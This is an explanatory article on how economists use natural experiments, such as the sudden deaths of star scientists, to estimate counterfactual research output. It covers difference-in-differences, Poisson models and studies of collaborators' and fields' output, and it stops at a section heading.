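# Natural experiments in the economics of science: estimating what research would have happened anyway

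## The question of what would have happened anyway, and the designs that address it

The economics of science studies who does research, who pays for it, and what the money and effort produce. Much of the work in this field tries to estimate how much research the world lost or gained because of an event, such as a scientist's death, a government's expulsion of professors, or a funding agency's rejection of an applicant. To do this, economists have to compare what happened with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the event and is never observed. In the counterfactual, any person, group, money or access that the event added would be absent, and any that it removed would still be present.

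The obvious ways to estimate what would have happened anyway tend to mislead. Suppose a department's output doubles in the five years after a famous chemist arrives. The chemist may well have picked the department because it was already improving, and other good people may have come for the same reason. Influential researchers choose promising topics, able colleagues and good moments, so things go well around them whether or not they are the cause. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, point out that scientists choose their collaborators deliberately, which makes it hard to tell whether a star's coauthors publish a lot because of the star or were already productive.

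Citation counts are flawed in a different way, because they don't measure what science would have lost without a paper. A thousand later authors may find a paper worth citing even though a rival group would have published the same result three months later. Without the paper, most of those authors would have cited the rivals, and science would have lost three months.

Statistical adjustment solves only part of the problem, because economists can adjust only for what they can measure. *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics* (Angrist and Pischke, 2010) notes that studies commonly found that children in smaller classes did worse on tests, even after controlling for demographic differences, probably because schools often put struggling children into small classes. Angrist and Pischke also recall a 1986 test by the economist Robert LaLonde, who applied the usual statistical methods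 to an American job-training scheme for which there was also a randomised trial. His results typically differed quite a bit from the trial's. In their view, such studies lacked a research design, meaning an identifiable reason, unrelated to how people would have fared anyway, why some got the treatment and others did not.

### Five quantities

Before choosing a design, one has to decide what to estimate. People use "counterfactual impact" for at least five different things:

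- the person's own lost output, meaning the papers, tools or discoveries that the scientist would have produced after the event and did not;
- collaborators' output, meaning how much more or less the scientist's coauthors and colleagues produce;
- the field's total output, which adds up the work of collaborators, rivals and newcomers;
- the field's direction, meaning which problems, methods and sources people in it take up, whatever the volume of work;
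- replacement time, meaning how much later a result would have appeared if its actual discoverers had not produced it.

A contribution can score high on one of these measures and near zero on another. If a biologist wins a race for an important result by a month, the result may be a large part of the biologist's own output, but its replacement time is only a month. A statistician who writes little but repairs everyone else's experiments has almost no output of their own, yet their colleagues might produce much less without them. When a dominant scientist dies, collaborators can publish far fewer papers while outsiders enter the field with different ideas, so the field's total output hardly changes but its direction does. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, found roughly this pattern in biomedicine.

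That last case also shows that a loss to some scientists may not be an equal loss to science. Economists call it displacement when some researchers or topics gain at the expense of others, so that the total grows by less than those gains, or not at all. The same can happen with losses. If rivals take up the dead scientist's problems, the decline among collaborators is larger than the loss to science as a whole.

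Studies of a scientist's death or dismissal have a further limit, because the loss does not undo what the scientist had already taught, built and published. A full accounting would include the benefits the field drew from the scientist while alive, but Azoulay and colleagues concede in *Superstar Extinction* that they "can think of no experiment, natural or otherwise," that would capture them.

### Potential outcomes and natural experiments

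Economists usually state the problem in terms of potential outcomes. For a given scientist and year, let Y(1) be the number of papers the scientist writes if the event strikes (say, a close coauthor dies) and Y(0) the number if it does not. The effect on that scientist is Y(1) − Y(0). Only one of the two ever happens, so nobody can calculate the effect for an individual. What economists can estimate, given some assumptions, is an average over everyone whom the event struck:

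average effect = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | affected],

where E stands for the average over the group named after the bar. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, a survey of the method described below, call this the average treatment effect on the treated. "Treatment" here just means the event, welcome or not.

If a lottery decided which scientists lost a coauthor, those who lost one and those who didn't would be alike on average, and the second group's output could stand in for the first group's missing Y(0). No such lottery exists, so economists use natural experiments, which are events outside their control that change some units and not others for reasons unrelated to how those units would otherwise have fared. A laboratory head's sudden heart attack is an example. A well-known example from outside science is the Mariel boatlift from Cuba, which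 raised Miami's labour force by about 7% in three months. As Angrist and Pischke recount, the economist David Card used it to study the effects of immigration. A quasi-experimental method estimates a causal effect from such an event instead of from deliberate random assignment.

Titiunik (2020), in *Natural Experiments*, distinguishes three senses of the term "natural experiment". Some researchers reserve it for cases where somebody other than the investigator ran an actual lottery, as when Texas state senators drew slips of paper from a bowl to see who would serve two years and who four. Others apply it where an outside event assigned the treatment "as if" at random, and still others use it for almost any comparison of treated with untreated units. Titiunik's own definition requires that the investigator neither designs nor carries out the assignment, does not know its probabilities, and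 can point to an external factor that made it a matter of chance. On this view, a natural experiment is a kind of observational study, and it is a mistake to treat it as a slightly imperfect randomised trial. It has two advantages over other observational studies. The event clearly separates the periods before and after treatment, which allows some checks, and it gives an objective reason to think the groups are comparable, although nobody can test that reason directly.

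In the economics of science, nearly all the events are "as if" random, so a study's credibility depends heavily on the explanation of why the event affected some researchers and not others. A purge that dismissed professors for their ancestry makes a better natural experiment than one that dismissed them for being unproductive.

Many of these events also happened decades ago. Cantoni and Yuchtman (2020), in *Historical Natural Experiments*, give three reasons for using such events. Historians want to understand what caused what in a particular setting. Economists who study growth and development look for past events that they can link to conditions today. Others look for a "clean" event, in any context, that lets them test a theory or estimate a quantity. Most work on science seems to fall into this last group. A common drawback of this approach is that the cleanest event may involve people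 and institutions rather unlike the ones a reader cares about.

### Difference-in-differences

The workhorse method is difference-in-differences: the change in the affected group minus the change in a comparison group over the same period. An invented example will make it concrete. Some researchers each lose a senior colleague. They averaged 10 papers a year before the loss and 9 after it. Comparison researchers, who lost nobody, averaged 10 papers before and 9.8 after. The estimate is

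(9 − 10) − (9.8 − 10) = −1 − (−0.2) = −0.8.

So the colleague's death reduced each of their outputs by 0.8 papers a year, or 8% of the original 10. A simple before-and-after comparison would have put the loss at a full paper, because it would have included a small decline that affected everybody.

The calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the event, the affected and comparison groups would have changed by the same amount. In this example, the affected researchers would also have fallen from 10 to 9.8. The groups can start at different levels, so one can compare a brilliant department with an ordinary one if both would have gained or lost the same number of papers without the event.

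The assumption could fail in either direction. Suppose the affected researchers worked in a specialty that was running out of good problems, and would have fallen to 9.5 papers even without the death. The true effect of the death is then −0.5, and the estimate of −0.8 overstates the loss. If they were instead younger than the comparison group and their output was still rising, they might have reached 10.5, and the true effect is −1.5. The four averages are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to detect either error.

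A second assumption, which gets less attention, is that the event has no effect before it happens. Roth and colleagues call this "no anticipation". If a scientist dies after a long illness, coauthors may have begun to look for new partners, or lost time to worry, years before the death. The "before" figure then already contains part of the effect. This is why *Superstar Extinction* covers only sudden and unexpected deaths.

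An event study partially checks both assumptions by making a separate difference-in-differences estimate for each year before and after the event. For a scientist's death, an economist might plot the gap between bereaved and comparison coauthors from ten years before to fifteen years after. If the gap stays flat until the death and widens afterwards, that is some evidence for the assumptions. The plot also shows whether the effect fades or grows over time, which a single average hides.

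A flat line before the event does not prove parallel trends, because the assumption concerns what would have happened afterwards without the event. The specialty might have begun to decline in the year of the death anyway. Roth and colleagues also warn that tests for diverging trends often have little power, so a real divergence can go unnoticed in noisy data, and that proceeding only with the cases that pass the test introduces selection bias. *Efficient Difference-in-Differences and Event Study Estimators* (2025) separates two versions of the assumption that applied work tends to blur. The first requires parallel trends only after the event and uses units that the event never reaches as the comparison group. The second requires parallel trends in all periods, which is a stronger assumption but lets the economist also use units that the event has not reached yet.

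Some newer methods replace the yes-or-no test with a range of possible effects. Researchers may assume, for instance, that the groups would have drifted apart after the event by no more than they ever did before it. If the largest earlier drift in the invented example was 0.3 papers, the effect lies between −1.1 and −0.5. This range is less precise than the single estimate of −0.8, but it probably reflects the uncertainty better.

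Scientists die in different years, which can also bias the estimate. For a long time, the standard regression pooled all the years and all the deaths. Roth and colleagues explain that this regression partly compares newly affected units with units affected earlier. If the harm grows over time, the earlier group is still declining when it serves as the benchmark, so the comparison understates the harm to the newly affected group. In bad cases, the estimate can have the opposite sign from every individual effect. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing affected units only with units that are still unaffected.

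Economists often also build a matched comparison group, made up of unaffected units that resemble the affected ones on the features that matter. *Superstar Extinction* pairs each coauthor of a star who died with a coauthor of a living star, choosing pairs with similar career ages, publication records and histories of collaboration. Matching makes parallel trends more believable, but it cannot balance features that nobody recorded, such as the promise of an unfinished project.

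### When the comparison group feels the event too

The designs described so far assume that the event did not affect the comparison researchers. That is a strong assumption in science, because researchers compete for the same grants and read the same papers. Effects on people whom the event did not directly affect are called spillovers. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) calls spillovers one of the main unresolved challenges in policy evaluation and notes that most applied studies assume there are none to keep the analysis tractable.

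The direction of the error depends on the direction of the spillover. Suppose, in the invented example, that the colleague's ideas had also helped the comparison group, and that without the death its members would have stayed at 10 papers instead of slipping to 9.8. The affected researchers would then have stayed at 10 as well, so the true effect on them is −1 and the estimate of −0.8 is too small. *Difference-in-Differences Estimation with Spatial Spillovers* (2021) derives the same result for neighbouring regions, where economists underestimate a policy's effect on its targets if nearby comparison areas share in the benefit.

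Now suppose that the comparison researchers gained by taking over the dead colleague's grants and problems, and that without the death their output would have fallen to 9.6 papers. The true effect on the affected group is then −0.6, so the estimate of −0.8 overstates the loss. If the groups are the same size, the net loss to science as a whole is 0.4 papers per affected researcher, half the estimate, because each affected researcher lost 0.6 papers and each comparison researcher gained 0.2.

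Finding scientists unaffected by an event can be hard. Azoulay and colleagues drew their sample of deaths from 10,349 elite life scientists, whose coauthors made up 65% of the relevant labour market. As a check, they dropped affected and comparison scientists who were close together in the coauthorship network, and their results held. This check addresses spillovers through coauthorship, but not through competition for a fixed pot of grant money, which affects even scientists who have never met.

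### Instruments and cutoffs

Two other designs don't rely on a single dramatic event. One uses an instrumental variable, which changes who is affected but influences the outcome in no other way. *Peer Review and the Diffusion of Ideas* (2025) uses this design to study whether inviting scholars to review a manuscript spreads its ideas. Scholars who pay attention to an invitation may already have been interested in the topic, so simply comparing them with those who don't would be misleading. The instrument is the day the invitation was sent. Roughly 10% of about 551,000 invitations went out on a weekend, when scholars may be more or less likely to look at them for reasons unrelated to the manuscript.

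Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of people invited on a weekday read the abstract and 6% go on to cite the paper, compared with 50% and 5.5% of people invited at a weekend. Dividing the 0.5-point gap in citing by the 10-point gap in reading gives 0.05, so reading raises the chance of citing by 5 percentage points. This holds for people whose reading depends on the day; those who read every invitation contribute nothing to the estimate. It also holds only if the day affects citing through reading alone. If journals whose editors work at weekends handle different sorts of manuscripts, some of the gap in citing has another source, and dividing by 0.10 multiplies that error by ten.

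A regression discontinuity compares cases just above and just below a cutoff. For example, if a funding agency scores applications and funds those above a cutoff, an economist can compare the later papers of applicants who barely cleared it with those of applicants who barely missed it. The two groups should be nearly alike in everything except the funding, as long as nobody could adjust scores to get particular applications funded. The estimate applies to applicants near the cutoff, not to the very best or the very worst.

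### Why economists count papers with Poisson models

Publication counts are awkward to analyze because they cannot fall below zero, a few scientists have very high counts, and scientists often go a year without publishing. In the sample for *Superstar Extinction*, 24.8% of the yearly observations on collaborators were zeros. Economists often take logarithms of other skewed quantities, such as income, because a small difference in logs is close to a percentage change. They cannot do this for years with no publications, because zero has no logarithm.

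A common solution was to add one and use log(1 + papers). Chen and Roth (2022), in *Logs with zeros?*, show that economists should not read the result as a percentage, because it depends on the units of measurement. When a scientist drops from 1 paper to 0, log(1 + papers) changes by −0.69. If each paper instead counts as 100 quality points, the same drop becomes −4.6. For a drop from 10 papers to 9, the scale makes almost no difference (−0.10 versus −0.11). The choice of units therefore determines how much scientists who start or stop publishing affect the estimate. When Chen and Roth re-ran published studies that used a similar formula, multiplying the outcome by 100 changed the estimate by more than 100% in half of them.

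They also prove that when the data contain zeros, no measure can have all three of these properties: it is an average of individual effects, it stays the same when the units change, and it can be determined from the data. Poisson regression, a standard model for counts, lacks the first property. It estimates the average effect as a percentage of the average that the group would have had without the event. A scientist with 30 papers a year therefore counts for more in the estimate than one with a single paper, so the method suits questions about total output better than questions about the typical career.

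The model takes the expected number of papers to be an exponential function:

expected papers = exp(a + b × after + other terms),

where "after" equals 1 for affected scientists once the event has happened and 0 otherwise. The other terms allow for calendar year, career age and lasting differences between scientists. Moving "after" from 0 to 1 multiplies expected papers by exp(b), so the percentage change is

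100 × (exp(b) − 1).

One coefficient in *Superstar Extinction* is −0.092, which corresponds to a fall of 8.8%, since exp(−0.092) is about 0.912. Small coefficients are close to the proportional change, but large ones are not. A coefficient of 0.5 means a rise of 65%, and −0.5 means a fall of 39%. The estimates remain sound in large samples as long as the formula for the average is right, even if the counts don't follow a Poisson distribution.

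For the invented researchers, the model compares the share of output each group kept. The affected group kept 90% and the comparison group 98%, and 0.90/0.98 is 0.918, which gives b = −0.0852 and a loss of 8.2%. This is slightly more than the earlier 8% because the loss is now measured against the 9.8 papers they would have written, rather than the 10 they used to write. The parallel-trends assumption is now that both groups would otherwise have had the same percentage change in output, rather than the same change in number of papers. When the groups start from very different levels, the two versions can give different estimates. If the comparison researchers had gone from 20 papers to 19.6, subtraction would give a loss of 0.6 papers, or 6%, while the Poisson model would still give 8.2%.

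## The deaths of star scientists: what happened to their collaborators

A scientist's sudden death ends collaborations that neither side chose to end, so it can be used to measure how one scientist affects another's work. Azoulay and colleagues were, as far as they knew, the first to use deaths in this way. In *Superstar Extinction*, they estimated how much star scientists' collaborators published after the star died, compared with what they would have published had the star lived. They defined stars as researchers in roughly the top 5% of their profession by funding, citations, patents or honours.

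### From 10,349 stars to 112 sudden deaths

The authors began with 10,349 American life scientists who met at least one of seven criteria. Four are based on a scientist's whole career: very large grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research; very high citation counts; at least 17 patents; and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. The other three are awards for younger or mid-career scientists, so the sample also includes people whose best work may still have been ahead of them.

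The study kept the 248 scientists in this pool who died between 1979 and 2003, at 67 or younger, while still publishing or winning grants. The researchers looked up the causes of death in obituaries and asked former collaborators about ten unclear cases. They removed 136 scientists, mostly cancer patients, whose colleagues could have seen the death coming. The remaining 112 died of heart attacks, plane crashes, diving accidents and similar causes. They were 57 years old on average and had published about 140 papers each. Their output had not been falling before they died, which suggests that the selection excluded scientists who were already winding down their careers.

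To find the collaborators, the authors matched the names on the stars' papers to a roster of 230,000 faculty members at American medical schools. They found 5,267 coauthors, an average of 47 per star. These are mostly established researchers rather than students or technicians, and the roster leaves out institutions such as MIT and Berkeley. Most ties were loose. The median coauthor had written only one paper with the star, and on average nine years had passed since the last joint paper. The study therefore provides fairly little evidence about projects that were under way when the star died.

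The study matched 5,064 of these coauthors with coauthors of living stars. It sorted everybody into 51,200 cells by six features: the year of the coauthor's degree, the coauthor's recent publications, their earlier publications, the number of papers they had written with the star, the time since the last one, and the star's citations. Each counterpart was drawn at random from the same cell. Research field was not one of the features, so an immunologist whose star had died could be matched with a physiologist.

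### The regression, term by term

The model is a Poisson regression of the kind described above:

expected output = exp(β₀ + β₁ × after + f(career age) + δ(year) + γ(pair)).

Output is the number of papers a coauthor publishes in a year, each weighted by its journal's impact factor, which measures how often the journal's average article is cited. The constant β₀ sets the general level of output, and β₁ is the effect of the death. The variable "after" switches to 1 in the year following the death.

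The other terms are standard controls. The term f(career age) uses 17 age brackets, and δ(year) is a separate constant for each calendar year. A constant for each pair of coauthor and star, γ(pair), accounts for lasting differences between people, so β₁ reflects only changes in the same person's output over time.

All the coauthors of one star are exposed to the same death, and their outcomes may be correlated for other reasons too. "Superstar Extinction" therefore allows for correlated errors among coauthors of the same star. As a result, the precision of the estimates depends more on the number of deaths (112) than on the number of coauthors (5,267).

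### How large the loss was, and when it came

Coauthors' quality-adjusted output fell by 8.8% in the regression without the matched counterparts and by 8.2% with them. The standard error of the 8.2% estimate implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 13%. Some of the fall occurs simply because coauthors can no longer write papers with the star. Counting only papers written without the star reduces the losses to 5.5% and 5.3%. The published range of 5 to 8% comes from these two sets of estimates.

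Each star had 47 coauthors in the sample, so a 5% loss per coauthor adds up to about as much independent output each year as two and a half average coauthors produce. The loss in distinct papers is probably smaller, because a lost paper that two of these coauthors would have written together counts once for each of them.

The decline grew year by year and became statistically significant only three to four years after the death. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that coauthors needed time to use up the star's last ideas, and that many would not have felt the loss until their next grant application, since NIH grants typically last three to five years. They found no recovery even 15 years later, which makes grief an unlikely explanation. The estimates for the most distant years rest on fewer deaths, because the data end in 2006 and cover a full 15 years after the death only for stars who died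 by 1991.

Some coauthors lost much more than others. Those with no other star collaborator lost 15.3% of their output. The effect was larger for coauthors early in their careers and indistinguishable from zero for those more than 25 years past their degree. The most decorated coauthors, such as members of the National Academy of Sciences, lost almost nothing. Among coauthors who were stars themselves, the number of papers in the top 1% by citations fell by 15%, while most other categories of paper fell by 6 to 9%.

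Two checks support a causal reading. The first assigned fake dates of death to living stars and estimated the effect on their coauthors, which was almost exactly zero. The second repeated the analysis for the 136 stars whose deaths colleagues could have anticipated. The estimated effect was smaller, and output seemed to start slipping slightly before the death, as one would expect if people had begun to adjust. Because the analysis did not match on field, the main remaining worry is that the stars who died may have happened to work in specialties that were about to decline. The similar trends before the deaths make this less likely but can't exclude it.

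### Lost skills, lost patronage or lost ideas

The authors consider three explanations for why a coauthor's death would cause a professor to publish less, even when the two wrote only one paper together, nine years earlier. The evidence on some of these explanations is stronger than on others.

There is good evidence that missing skills in current teams don't fully explain the coauthors' losses. If coauthors had suffered because their teams could not replace the star's skills, those who worked most closely or most recently with the star should have lost the most. Coauthors with ten or more joint papers did lose slightly more than those with one or two, as did those who had published with the star in the past three years, but neither difference was significant. Even coauthors with only one or two joint papers lost 5.5% of the output they produced without the star. The evidence that missing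 skills don't matter is weaker, because the estimate for the closest coauthors is imprecise enough to allow an extra loss of nearly 15%.

Another possibility is that stars acted as gatekeepers who steered money and contacts to their friends. If so, much of the coauthors' loss may be displacement, with the grants going to somebody else. But coauthors did not lose significantly more when the star had sat on an NIH review panel, had been especially central in the coauthorship network, had been especially well funded, or had trained them. I would put little weight on the review-panel result because only about 4.5% of the stars, or five people, had sat on a panel in the previous five years. The paper acknowledges that it could not test for influence over journal editors.

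The third explanation is that coauthors lost a source of ideas. The paper measures how far each coauthor's papers shared subject keywords with the star's, leaving out joint papers. The quarter with the most overlap lost 10.9% on top of the 6.5% that the rest lost. (The paper's text gives 12.2%, but its coefficient of −0.115 converts to 10.9%.) Coauthors of the most heavily cited stars also lost more, but working at the same institution as the star made no significant difference. The economist Fabian Waldinger likewise found no effect on the department colleagues of scientists dismissed by Nazi Germany.

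These results fit the explanation, but the evidence is circumstantial, as the authors say. The keyword result only just reaches the usual threshold for significance, and the result for heavily cited stars doesn't reach it. A declining specialty would also most hurt the coauthors who worked on the star's own topics, so the keyword result could reflect either the loss of the star's ideas or bad luck in the choice of field.

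### When the stars die in different years

The 112 deaths were spread over 25 years, so the bias from staggered timing described earlier could affect the estimates. In an extreme case, it can hide an effect completely. Suppose that A and B would each write 10 papers a year if nobody died. A's star dies first, and A writes 9 papers in the first year and 8 in the second. B's star dies a year later, so B writes 10 and then 9. The true effect on B in the second year is −1. With A as the comparison, however, the estimate is

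(9 − 10) − (8 − 9) = 0.

A's loss grew from 1 paper to 2 in the year that B first lost 1, so the two changes cancel. If a third researcher, C, has not had a collaborator die and stays at 10 papers, comparing B with C gives the correct answer of −1.

Azoulay and colleagues partly foresaw this. They warned against using coauthors whose star had died earlier as a comparison if the loss from a death grows over time, as their own results show it does. They also described the opposite error. Collaborations may become more productive at first and later fade, and a regression without suitable comparisons could mistake the fading for an effect of the death.

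The matched coauthors of living stars serve as C and are meant to correct both errors. They do so only partly, because the regression still makes some of the bad comparisons. Adding them moved the estimate only from 8.8% to 8.2%, so either both errors are small or they roughly offset each other.

Newer estimators avoid the bad comparisons. Si and Wang (2026), in *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity*, apply several of them to a new set of deaths. Their main one, the imputation method of Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess, first estimates the year effects and the lasting differences between people using only observations from before a bereavement, so A's output after the death of A's star never enters the prediction for B. It then predicts what each bereaved coauthor would have published and averages the gaps between actual and predicted output. A second method, by Sun and Abraham,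 estimates a separate effect for each group of coauthors bereaved in the same year by comparing it with those bereaved last, then averages across groups.

### Coauthors who think alike and coauthors who don't

Si and Wang searched publication records for productive life scientists whose output had fallen within two years from more than 20 papers a year to fewer than three. They found 102, and used obituaries and similar sources to identify 63 who had died unexpectedly and prematurely between 1995 and 2008. These 63 scientists had 9,006 coauthors, which gave 9,263 pairs of scientist and coauthor. The search would have missed any star whose name kept appearing on many papers long after death.

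Their main question was whether the loss depends on how similar the two researchers' expertise was. They treat two journals as close if they cite the same journals in similar proportions, and give each pair of journals a distance between 0 and 1. The distance between two researchers is the average over every pairing of one's papers with the other's, leaving out joint papers:

distance between i and j = Σₐ Σ_b (share of i's papers in journal a) × (share of j's papers in journal b) × (distance between a and b).

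They then divided the pairs into the closest 40%, the middle 45% and the most distant 15%. The middle group's output did not change significantly after the death. The table shows how the other two groups' output changed relative to the middle group's.

| Outcome | Close coauthors | Distant coauthors |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | −11.1% | −13.5% |
| Papers weighted by journal impact | −18.3% | −3.5% (not significant) |
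| Papers above the median in citations | −13.3% | −9.8% |
| Papers in the top 15% by citations | −10.6% | −3.9% (not significant) |

The loss in quality fell mainly on close coauthors, while the loss in quantity was larger for the closest and most distant coauthors than for those in between. Si and Wang suggest that close coauthors lose the tacit knowledge behind excellent papers, whereas distant ones lose a specialist who is hard to replace, as when a cell biologist loses a statistician.

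The U-shape is the less certain of the two findings. The authors chose the three groups after looking at plots of the data, although they report that other cutoffs gave similar results. A formal test for a U-shape was not significant (p = 0.16). The figures in the table also come from an ordinary Poisson regression, not from the newer estimators. When the authors ran the imputation method separately for each group, close coauthors lost output, but distant coauthors appeared to gain. They attribute the gain to the method's linear form, which is poorly suited to skewed counts. A Poisson version of the method showed no significant long-run change for distant coauthors.

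The finding on quality has better support, partly because it agrees with the keyword result in *Superstar Extinction*. But the extra loss among close coauthors mostly disappeared when Si and Wang tried three other measures of distance. They argue that these measures put many coauthors in the wrong group, which would make the difference look smaller.

The newer estimators do confirm that coauthors as a whole lost output. The imputation method estimates a loss of 1.49 papers a year ten years after a death, with no sign of a divergence beforehand. The direction of this estimate is more trustworthy than its size. Coauthors averaged only 3.27 papers in the years in which they published, so the loss would be nearly half, far more than the Poisson results imply. Everyone in the sample eventually loses a star, the last of them in 2008, so the ten-year estimate can come only from the earliest deaths.

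### Helpful scientists and practised teams

Both of these studies define stars by their own output. Oettl (2012), in *Reconceptualizing Stars*, asked whether a scientist's helpfulness to others matters more. He measured helpfulness by the acknowledgements immunologists received in 50,541 articles in *The Journal of Immunology*. He counted scientists as helpful if they were in the top 20% for acknowledgements in any year, and as productive if they had reached the top 5% for both citations and impact-weighted papers.

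Of the 149 immunologists who died, 35 were both productive and helpful ("all-stars"), 28 were helpful but of average productivity ("mavens"), 17 were productive but not especially helpful ("lone wolves"), and 69 were neither. Coauthors' impact-weighted output, excluding papers written with the dead scientist, fell by 16% after the death of an all-star and by 14% after the death of a maven, relative to the change after the death of someone in the last group. The change after the death of a lone wolf was not distinguishable from the change in that group. The quality of the papers fell, but the number did not. Output fell more after the deaths of scientists whom others had thanked for criticism and advice than after the deaths of those thanked for materials or technical work, which again suggests that ideas matter.

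The maven result is the most informative. All-stars had more than twice as many citations as lone wolves, about 4,900 against 2,100, so the contrast could partly reflect eminence. Mavens had fewer than 1,000, yet their deaths harmed their coauthors' research nearly as much as the deaths of all-stars did. Mavens would not have stood out in a ranking by publications or citations. However, Oettl could not verify that the deaths were sudden, only 17 of the scientists were lone wolves, and authors sometimes thank people for their status rather than their help. He argues that anticipated deaths would make his estimates too small, since coauthors would have had time to make other arrangements.

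The loss looks different outside universities. In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) linked American patents to tax records and identified 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger. They paired each one with a living inventor of the same age who had applied for the same number of patents, and assigned that inventor a fictitious death in the same year. They then compared 14,150 surviving co-inventors of the deceased with 13,350 co-inventors of the living inventors. They had not matched the co-inventors themselves, so the close similarity of the two groups before the deaths supports the design.

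Eight years after a death, the survivors' earnings from work were 3.8% lower than they would otherwise have been, their total earnings were 4% lower, and their citation-weighted patents were 15% lower. Survivors had earned about $177,000 a year in total before the death, so 4% is roughly $7,000 a year. The tax records do not give causes of death, but the study also checked its results without inventors who had ever claimed deductions for high medical expenses.

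Jaravel and colleagues attribute most of the loss to "team-specific capital", meaning skills and experience useful only with a particular partner. The effect was larger when the two inventors had worked together intensively, and much smaller after excluding patents filed jointly with the deceased. To test other explanations, Jaravel and colleagues examined the dead inventors' coworkers and the co-inventors of their co-inventors, and concluded that neither disruption of the firm nor wider network effects could explain the result. They also found that the value of a partnership grew with shared experience, rather than being fixed by how well two people suited each other at the start.

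In *Superstar Extinction*, by contrast, more than half of the loss was in papers written without the star, and the intensity of the collaboration made little difference. Differences between the samples probably explain much of this contrast. The inventors who died were mostly ordinary, with 2.5 patent applications on average, and many of their partners lost a regular teammate. The life scientists lost an eminent colleague, but most of them were no longer working with that person.

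### Losses after a death and contributions before it

Estimates based on scientists' deaths leave out what the scientists had already given their field. Suppose a biochemist teaches 40 colleagues a new method in 1970, and they publish more over the next 20 years than they would have without it. When the biochemist dies in 1990, the colleagues still know the method, so their output may not fall. The estimated effect of the death would then be zero, even though the biochemist's contribution was large.

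Azoulay and colleagues estimate that coauthors lost 10.7% of their output when a star died at 60 or younger. For a separate group of 38 stars who died at 75 or older, the estimated loss is 5% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The older stars had probably already passed on most of what they had to give, rather than having contributed less over their lives.

Azoulay and colleagues knew of no experiment that could measure those earlier gains. They added that a full account would also have to subtract the losses from collaboration, such as time stars may have spent mentoring instead of doing their own research.

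## The deaths of star scientists: what happened to their fields

After a star dies, the field as a whole may publish as much as before even if the star's former coauthors publish less. Other researchers may take over the star's problems, or people with different ideas may move in. The physicist Max Planck expected the latter. He wrote that a new scientific truth prevails because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it, which is now known as Planck's principle. Earlier tests found little evidence that older scientists accept revolutionary theories more slowly than younger ones. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay and colleagues tested a milder version of the principle on everyday biomedical research, by counting who published in a star's subfields before and after the star died.

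### Building a subfield from text

The authors needed to define each subfield without using collaborations or citations, because these were among the things they wanted to measure. They started from every paper on which the star was the last author in the five years before the death. In the life sciences, the last author is normally the head of the laboratory. For each of these papers, they took the list of related articles in PubMed, the database of the American National Library of Medicine. PubMed compares articles by the words in their titles and abstracts and by subject keywords that professional indexers assign. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, in the online appendix to *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, describe the scoring rule, which amounts to

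similarity of a and b = Σ (rarity of term) × (weight of term in a) × (weight of term in b),

where the sum covers all the terms that the two articles share. A term gets more weight if few articles in the database contain it, or if the article uses it often.

The paper's example is the yeast geneticist Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003. In 1998, his laboratory published an article in *Science* on how budding yeast forms spores. PubMed lists 152 articles related to it. The authors removed reviews, editorials, articles published after 2006 and articles in minor journals, and the remaining 72 make up one subfield. Some are by Herskowitz's collaborators and others by people he may never have met. He was the last author on 12 papers in the last five years of his life, so he has 12 subfields. Subfields are narrow enough that half of all pairs belonging to the same star have no articles in common.

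To find comparison subfields, the authors looked for other 1998 articles in *Science* that had similar numbers of authors and citations and whose last author was a living star of similar age. Ten articles met these criteria. One was a study of the hepatitis C virus by the biophysicist Alan Perelson. The articles related to it form a comparison subfield, which is assigned a fictitious death in 2003. As in *Superstar Extinction*, the matching ignores topic, but yeast and hepatitis researchers rarely compete directly, which limits spillovers between the two groups.

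The full sample starts from 12,935 eminent American life scientists. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. They had worked in 3,076 subfields, and the comparison group is 31,142 subfields of living stars.

PubMed's lists of related articles vary in length. If the length were fixed, other people's papers would automatically fill the places that the dead star's papers would have taken, which could create the appearance of newcomers where there were none. The most distant articles on the lists were also about as similar to the star's paper in the affected subfields as in the comparison subfields. Rebuilding the subfields with a minimum similarity score instead of PubMed's limits made the newcomers' estimated gain somewhat larger, although activity also began to rise slightly before the death.

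### Fewer papers by collaborators, more by everyone else

The regression is a Poisson model like the one for coauthors, with one extra term:

expected papers = exp(β₀ + β₁ × after + β₂ × after × affected + f(subfield age) + δ(year) + γ(subfield)).

Here "after" equals 1 following a real or fictitious death. β₁ measures the change common to both groups around that time, and β₂ measures the effect of the death. The β₁ term is useful because a subfield built around a recent paper tends to peak around the time of that paper and then shrink, whether or not the scientist dies.

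After a star's death, papers by the star's collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, and papers by non-collaborators rose by 8.6%. The total rose by 5.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1% to 11%. NIH grants followed the same pattern. Both changes grew over time, and after about five years the non-collaborators' gain fully offset the collaborators' loss.

The percentages are compatible because collaborators wrote only about 11% of the papers. In a subfield with 100 papers a year, the collaborators' 11 papers would fall by 20.7%, or 2.3 papers, and the other 89 would rise by 8.6%, or 7.7 papers. The net gain of 5.4% is close to the estimated 5.2%.

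The collaborators' loss is much larger than the 5 to 8% in *Superstar Extinction*, probably in part because the larger figure counts only papers on the star's topics. Collaborators who moved to other topics would lower that count without publishing less overall.

These rises are relative. In the raw averages, activity falls after the death in both groups, but outsiders slow the decline in the subfields that lost a star.

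The total also leaves out the star's own papers, so that the star's disappearance would not itself count as a decline. Stars had written about 15% of the papers in their subfields. A 5% rise in everyone else's papers would probably not make up for losing them.

How much everyone else's total rose depends on how a field is defined. It rose by 25% when Azoulay and colleagues pooled each star's subfields into one, and by 10% in the larger subfields built with the minimum similarity score. They describe the pooled results as similar to the main ones, but 25% is a substantial expansion, whereas the main estimate of 5% could be no rise. None of these estimates shows a fall in other people's work. The gain among non-collaborators is also less secure than it first appears. It shrinks to 5% and is no longer distinguishable from zero when each affected subfield has only one, randomly chosen comparison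 subfield.

### Who moved in, and what they brought

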